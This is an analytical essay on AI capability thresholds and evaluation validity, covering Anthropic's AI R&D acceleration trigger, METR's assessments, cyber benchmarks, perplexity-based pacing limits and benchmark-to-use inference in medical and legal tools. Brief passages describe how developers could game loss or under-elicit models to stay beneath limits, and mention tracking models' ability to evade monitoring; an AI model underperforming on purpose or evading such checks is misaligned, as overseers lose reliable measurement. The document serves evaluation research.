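The wording changed in July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions in the new policy. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating the work rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

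"Plausibly" makes the threshold easier to cross, because nobody has to prove the cause. "Fastest" makes it harder, because the higher rate is the one that has to be doubled. If progress on an index ran at a rate of 1 before April 2024 and 1.9 afterwards, doubling the earlier rate would require only 2, while doubling the later rate would require 3.8.

Anthropic's estimates then approached the threshold. Its public risk report in August stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

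*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists later figures of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model, and about 1.9 when unreleased models are included. In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

With a firm boundary at 2, a pace of 1.97 counts as a "no" and 2.03 as a "yes", although no one can measure the pace that precisely. The verdict could therefore change between reports without any meaningful change in the risk.

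### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether research at the company had actually sped up, rather than whether a model could do sample research tasks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR study of internal benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, which included interviews with about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

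The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Models are also strongest on well-defined tasks.

METR based its conclusions mostly on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for such work. That makes its judgment more trustworthy than a company's own, but readers still can't check it.

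On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning.

Based on METR's findings, Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra also estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Progress normally comes from better methods at a rate m and from more computing power at a rate c. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, doubling total progress requires methods to contribute 2(m + c) − c, or 2m + c. This is 2 + c/m times their normal rate, which is 2.5 times if c is half of m and 3 times if the two are equal.

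Finding better methods also takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that making researchers four times as productive doubles the rate at which they find better methods. Anthropic's April estimate was more pessimistic. It calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the reported fourfold gain, or about 40 times. If each equal percentage increase in productivity has the same effect, the two sets of assumptions give these results:

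| Productivity reported by staff | Pace of progress on Anthropic's April estimate | Pace on Cotra's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times, in April | 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 12 times, in informal reports by November | 1.6 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

Whether November's figure reaches a doubling depends on how much researchers' productivity affects progress. April's figure falls short either way. Cotra's fuller estimate is that keeping progress at double speed would now take a roughly tenfold productivity gain, because easy discoveries run out sooner. The informal reports would still be slightly above that, but self-reported productivity could easily be wrong by more than this margin.

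In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Such a safety case holds only until the models improve, so the developer has to make it again for each new model, using tests that the new model can still fail.

### Finding flaws and building exploits

Negative claims also go wrong when one name covers two capabilities. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a leap in cybersecurity skills, and sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding weaknesses in software from building exploits, which take advantage of a known weakness.

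Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Some of the disagreement arose because people were comparing two different versions of Mythos Preview, and the early one was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they could not show how far ahead the later version was, but newer and harder tests revealed the gap.

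The highest achievable score on a test may be well below 100%. For one benchmark, the designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the items were solvable, so Epoch AI treated 65% as full marks. A model that solved 60% of the items would then have about 92% of the achievable score. Someone who didn't know this might take the 40% it failed as evidence of limited ability.

Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses, so it looked at the number of serious weaknesses recorded by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Greater ability may not explain all of the increase, because Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses if someone had put as much effort into searching with them.

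Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and gave four false alarms when it examined curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging how serious each weakness was.

An attacker needs to find weaknesses and build exploits for them. A low score on building exploits would support the claim that a model can't carry out a whole attack alone, but not the claim that it adds nothing to an attack, because an attacker could use the model to find weaknesses and get the exploits from another tool or person. A developer who wants to rule out both kinds of help needs to test each ability separately, and there are hardly any suitable tests for finding weaknesses.

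### A threshold relative to the best models

The thresholds so far have each described something a model could do, but the EU's AI Act includes one that compares a model with other models. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. A model can qualify by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

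On a natural reading, the standard rises whenever the best models improve, so the meaning of a fixed score changes. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test when the best model scores 72, and regulators treat that as a match. A year later, the best model scores 90. The first model no longer matches the best one, even though it still has all its earlier capabilities, including any dangerous ones.

Suppose a model needs the skill represented by a score of 80 to cause serious harm. In the first year, the leading model scored below 80, so it had high-impact capabilities but lacked the dangerous one. In the second year, a model that scored 82 had the dangerous capability, even though it was eight points behind the leader. Falling short of the most advanced models therefore does not show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

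With a relative definition, legislators don't have to predict which skills will matter or rewrite the law each time a benchmark becomes too easy, and the law covers the newest models, whose risks people understand least. The Act also presumes high-impact capabilities in models trained with more than 10^25 operations. This fixed threshold is easy to check but doesn't depend on what the model can do.

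Anthropic combines the two approaches in the definition of catastrophic risk it uses for legal compliance. The definition covers the most advanced models at any given time and sets fixed amounts of harm, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. Anyone applying it still has to establish which test scores correspond to that much harm.

### Loss or an index as a limit

People who want to limit AI development before models acquire dangerous capabilities need a measure for the limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which doesn't involve questions and answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the case for using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

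Perplexity comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then

loss = −average of log p.

A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so both measures rank models in the same order.

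Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. METR used an index of test scores to estimate that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast. These figures don't conflict, because they cover different companies and an equal drop in loss need not bring an equal gain in ability. But a rule triggered by "twice the previous pace" would need to specify which measure of pace it uses.

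Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models:

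| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the most advanced of the four by loss, but it is behind both o1 and o3 on the index. A limit that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, while a limit of 145 on the index would have done the reverse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show the same problem, since they had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

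Kaplan raised two further objections, according to oaoage. Developers can change their loss by altering how they train a model or format the test. And a limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Developers also measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare trends in loss at two companies but not the loss values themselves.

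Pachocki had acknowledged some of these difficulties. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four that the proposal names, including that companies are hard to compare, that the measure isn't linked to practical tests and that it neglects progress outside pretraining. They add that developers could game the measure, because a model could be extremely capable and still have terrible loss on ordinary text. For example, a model that never used the letter "Z" would give almost no probability to any word containing it.

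A limit based on an index of test scores reflects the effects of reinforcement learning, but the index depends on which benchmarks it includes, and outsiders can't check the private ones. A developer could also stay under the limit by eliciting the model's abilities poorly. The index is also imprecise once models become too capable for its tests, as Mythos Preview did.

Since the two measures miss different things, a limit that applied once a model crossed either line would be harder to avoid than a limit on one. In the example, it would have stopped both GPT-4.5 and o3. Pachocki's proposal allows this because it includes "other measurements", and Kaplan wants developers to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

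A loss of 0.89 or an index score of 145 doesn't show whether a model can build exploits or replace a research team, so a model that stays under such a limit could still have either capability. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit as a way to slow general progress, but they consider it weaker than other proposals and would prefer to use it alongside them.

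## From a benchmark result to a claim about safe use

Developers and buyers also draw conclusions from high scores, such as that a model is good enough to give medical advice. But a test of the model alone doesn't cover the finished product patients would use, how they would describe their symptoms to it, or how they would decide what to do with its answers.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues report a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Three language models given the full details of ten medical scenarios named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When members of the public used the same models to work through the scenarios, they named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge, did better than the people using the models.

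A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so some of the loss happened during the conversation and some afterwards. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users also failed to pick out the correct suggestions, a hard task when only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the usual substitutes for testing with people would not have predicted the problem. Scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with the results, and tests with simulated patients were only weakly correlated.

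*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) divides the fall in accuracy from 95% to 34% into steps. Accuracy was 83% when patients rather than doctors wrote the questions, and 64% when the exchange also took several turns. A benchmark that included both changes could have revealed 31 points of the gap. The other 30 points depended on what people did with the answers, which researchers can learn only by studying people. These figures come from one trial and may differ elsewhere.

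### Two sound results and an unsound conclusion

Reynolds states the general problem as a principle:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

When the conclusion of one inference is the starting point of another, the evidence for each can be good enough for its intended use while the evidence for the combined inference is not.

Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant law. In a separate study, lawyers who check the drafts of a legal research tool catch 99% of the invented citations. Suppose the tool also fails to find a controlling case, one that a court would have to follow, on 20% of requests. Both results are correct, but neither measures this failure. The benchmark supplies the law, so it doesn't test the search, and looking for citations that don't exist doesn't reveal a case that was left out. A firm might conclude from the two results that memos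 written by the tool and checked by a lawyer are reliable, even though a fifth of them have this serious defect.

Multiplying 90% by 99% gives 89%, but this figure does not account for the missing cases. Caban proposes multiplying in a related setting, the testing of agents. If creating the tasks, simulating the users and judging the results preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, 42% is left, which Caban presents as a rough upper limit. This is a useful reminder that losses accumulate, but the calculation can include only the stages that someone has thought of, and the firm had not thought of the search.

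Sellers of real legal tools made a similar unsupported inference. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and its competitors made comparable claims, on the grounds that their tools retrieved documents from trusted databases before answering. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such tools on about 200 legal queries. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of them, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about a third. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. These rates are from spring 2024 and don't describe the products on sale today.

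The dispute is partly about what counts as a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as one if it contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support it. LexisNexis's claim could be true only in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that another judge had decided.

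### Checking where one study ends and the next begins

Before anyone combines two studies, Reynolds would have them describe what each one covers in five fields. For a benchmark and a law firm's own study, the descriptions might be:

| Field | Benchmark | Law firm's study |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a base model | A research tool built on the model, plus a lawyer's review |
| Population | Questions written to the benchmark's rules | Research requests that meet the firm's written criteria |
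| Conditions | Supplied materials and a fixed prompt | The firm's legal database and review instructions |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A serious defect left in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

The two differ in all five fields, though someone could describe both as tests of "legal tasks". The studies can be linked in one argument only if the benchmark study's conclusion matches the starting point of the firm's study in every field. Each mismatch shows what further evidence the argument needs.

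Even a complete match is not enough. Suppose two systems draft memos for the same 200 requests, and the same lawyers review all the drafts and catch 90% of the defective ones:

| | Higher benchmark score | Lower benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 20 | 80 |
| Defects expected to survive review, at 10% | 2 | 8 |
| Defects that do survive | 8 | 2 |

The benchmark correctly predicted which system would produce fewer defective drafts. But that system's errors are mostly omitted cases, which reviewers overlook, while the other system's are mostly invented citations, which they notice. A firm that applied the average catch rate to both would choose the first system, even though more of its defective drafts would get past review.

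If review adds no new defects, the quantity the firm needs is

P(final defect | B) = P(draft defect | B) × P(missed in review | draft defect, B),

where B is the system's benchmark score. The review study supplied only P(missed in review | draft defect), which is an average over both systems. Using that average is safe if B provides no further information about which defects reviewers miss, and here it does.

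Reynolds accepts that this would be another mismatch if the outcome field had recorded the type of defect, as one could argue it should have. But a clerk can compare two written descriptions, whereas someone has to understand legal errors to realise that the type of defect matters.

The evidence for a chain may also be weaker than it looks if several studies use the same test items or related models. Twenty drafts from one system don't show how other systems would do.

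### Chains, agreement and replacement

Two favourable studies may form a chain, which Reynolds calls composition, or support the same claim separately, which is convergence. In convergence, a benchmark result and an expert's assessment might both suggest that a model can reason about law, although neither relies on the other.

Convergence can support a claim about what a test measures without supporting a claim about use. Reynolds cites research by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models questionnaires designed for people. The models' scores for sexism and racism correlated positively (0.47), as psychological theory predicts. But when the researchers ranked the models by their behavior on matched tasks, the rankings for these two traits ran opposite to those from the questionnaires.

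A study of the intended use can replace the benchmark for a particular decision. If a firm measures defects in its own reviewed memos, it doesn't need to know whether the base model can reason about law in general. But the firm's study doesn't confirm the broader claim based on the benchmark.

### A law firm in Ontario

Reynolds works through an invented case in which an employment-law firm considers a tool that searches a legal database and drafts one-page memos. The developer reports a high score for "legal reasoning". The argument from this score to safe use has several steps, and at most of them a familiar name hides a change:

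1. From benchmark questions to draft memos. "Legal reasoning" covers both, but the object changes from a model that reads supplied law to a tool that has to find it.
2. From drafts to final memos. "The tool's accuracy" now depends partly on the lawyer who reviews its work.
3. From one kind of request to another. "Employment law" includes questions about whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee should get, and the tool may be good at only one of them.
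4. From this version to the next. The product's name stays the same when the model or the database changes.
5. From defects to a decision. "Acceptable" depends on the firm's values and duties, as well as on the defect rate.

The firm tests the tool on 200 past requests of each kind. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers list the cases that each memo must cite. Scorers check the memos before and after review, and the firm repeats the test with similar but irrelevant cases added to the search results. It decides in advance to accept a defect rate of up to 3%, provided that no untraceable citation survives review. The invented results are:

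| Requests | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% limit on the final rate | Claim of safe use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 38 | 1 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice periods | 52 | 18 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice periods, irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

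Two defective memos in 200 is 1%, but the true rate could still be just above 3%, so the firm would need more cases to settle that claim. Averaging the two kinds of request would have hidden that the tool is suitable for only one of them. The calculation treats each memo as independent, but in a real study the same lawyers would review many of the memos, and the firm would have to allow for that.

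These results don't show whether the benchmark score predicts defective memos. The firm tested one tool built on one model, so the score was the same for all 400 requests and can't explain why some memos were defective and others weren't. Finding out would require testing several systems on the same requests.

The firm still has to compare its options, which include using the tool only for search suggestions and using it to draft, with either a full or a lighter review. It would need to consider how much of the lawyers' time each option takes and whether errors could reach a client or a court. A tool that saved drafting time but left more defects might be a bad choice.

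### What an average leaves out

A report can also break a chain by leaving out information that the next study needs. Suppose researchers score 100 items under normal conditions and again after a change, such as adding irrelevant text. If δᵢ is the change in item i's score, three summaries are possible:

- the average change, L = (1/N) Σ δᵢ
- instability, INS = (1/N) Σ |δᵢ|, which ignores whether a change is good or bad
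- worst-tail degradation, WTD, the average drop among the worst-affected tenth of items

Reynolds compares three imaginary sets of results:

| Results | L | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no item changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 50 items rise by 0.20 and 50 fall by 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C: no item changes, but ten have an expected loss of 0.80 both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average change is the same in all three. The other two summaries show the instability in B, but none of the three summaries separates A from C, because an error that occurs both times isn't a change. If the loss in C is an 80% chance of a serious legal error, the ten items could matter more to a law firm than anything in B.

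B's pattern also appears in real models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. GPT-4.1's average score on MMLU-Pro stayed the same to the nearest tenth of a point. But after a correction for chance variation, its scores on individual questions moved by an average of 4.3 points, and scores on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7. The newer GPT-5.5 was steadier, with corresponding figures of 2.4 and 10.0. Different models did worse on different questions, so a company can't use one model's results to predict which questions another will fail.

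Reynolds concludes that developers should keep the details a later study will need, including the result for each item, the prompts and tools, repeated answers, the marking decisions, the exact version of the model and any altered conditions they tested. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) goes further and calls for such data to be published routinely. It presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items, to show that this is feasible.

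Publishing the questions makes contamination more likely, and some data are private, so Reynolds would also accept controlled access or an independent auditor, as long as someone can check the claim that matters. That seems a better rule for safety tests than requiring publication, because the items may be sensitive.

### Does the audit add anything?

One objection to Reynolds is that Kane's theory already requires testers to support every inference between a score and its use. Reynolds agrees that a complete argument of that kind would include the connections between studies, and claims only to make them easier to check. Kane wrote that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, which assumes that each inference connects to the next. When different organisations produce the evidence, somebody has to check those connections.

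The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that the audit is a new theory of validity, but not against its use as a tool. Whether the tool works is still unknown. An evaluator could fill in every field and still rely on a poor answer key, or keep narrowing a failed claim until it passes. Reynolds proposes testing the audit by comparing the decisions of evaluators who use it with those of evaluators who don't.

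Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim instead. They ask whether it concerns something directly measurable or a construct, and whether the test measured that same thing. The answers determine which evidence matters most. They apply this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers:

| Claim based on a GPQA score | Main evidence needed |
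|---|---|
| The model can answer other questions of this kind | The items cover the subject, and the result holds in other settings |
| The model can answer scientific questions in general | GPQA scores also predict results on those questions |
| The model can reason | GPQA measures reasoning rather than knowledge or memory, in addition to the evidence above |

Salaudeen and colleagues also advise people to decide in advance how much risk to accept and to demand stronger evidence where mistakes could do more harm.

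Their framework could expose the law firm's mistake if someone stated the whole claim, that reviewed memos are free of serious defects, and asked what evidence supported it. But the firm might instead apply the framework separately to the developer's claim about the model and its own claim about the reviewers, find good evidence for both, and never ask whether the two together support the whole claim. Reynolds's audit is most useful in that case, but it doesn't provide a way to establish either claim, so the two approaches work best together.

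### Who can supply the evidence

A practical objection is that nobody can audit the whole chain. The developer doesn't see the firm's requests, and the firm doesn't see how the developer built and tested the model. Reynolds accepts this and divides the work:

| Developer | Company that uses the product |
|---|---|
| Describes the tested version, the items and the marking | Defines the tasks and samples them from its own records |
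| Reports known failures and results under altered conditions | Measures errors before and after human review |
| Says which updates would invalidate the results | Records which errors cause harm, and reports failures to the developer |

Raman and colleagues propose a form, called a BenchmarkCard, for part of this exchange. A benchmark's designers fill it in once with facts about the test, and each company considering relying on the benchmark marks whether those facts hold in its setting. For the medical trial, the designers would record that doctors wrote the scenarios, that each question was a single message and that the model's answer counted as the final decision. A company planning a chatbot for patients would have to mark that none of these facts holds in its setting.

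Dividing the work leaves gaps when one side can't or won't do its part. Reynolds considers a claim about harm to clients not ready for testing if nobody can observe whether errors reach them. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly warn that "validity cannot be outsourced", because the people who build tests, make claims and act on them have different incentives.

Few small firms could afford a blind study of 400 requests. Reynolds suggests that they instead check the tool against a modest number of closed files, then run it alongside normal work without using its memos. This smaller study could miss rare errors, so it would justify only a narrow use at first.

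After an update to the model, the database or the review procedure, the firm would need to recheck the steps the update affects. It could reuse its list of required cases and its scoring rules, but it would need new drafts to test. If the developer changes the model without notice and won't let the firm keep the tested version, the firm may have to restrict the tool to a narrower use or do without it.
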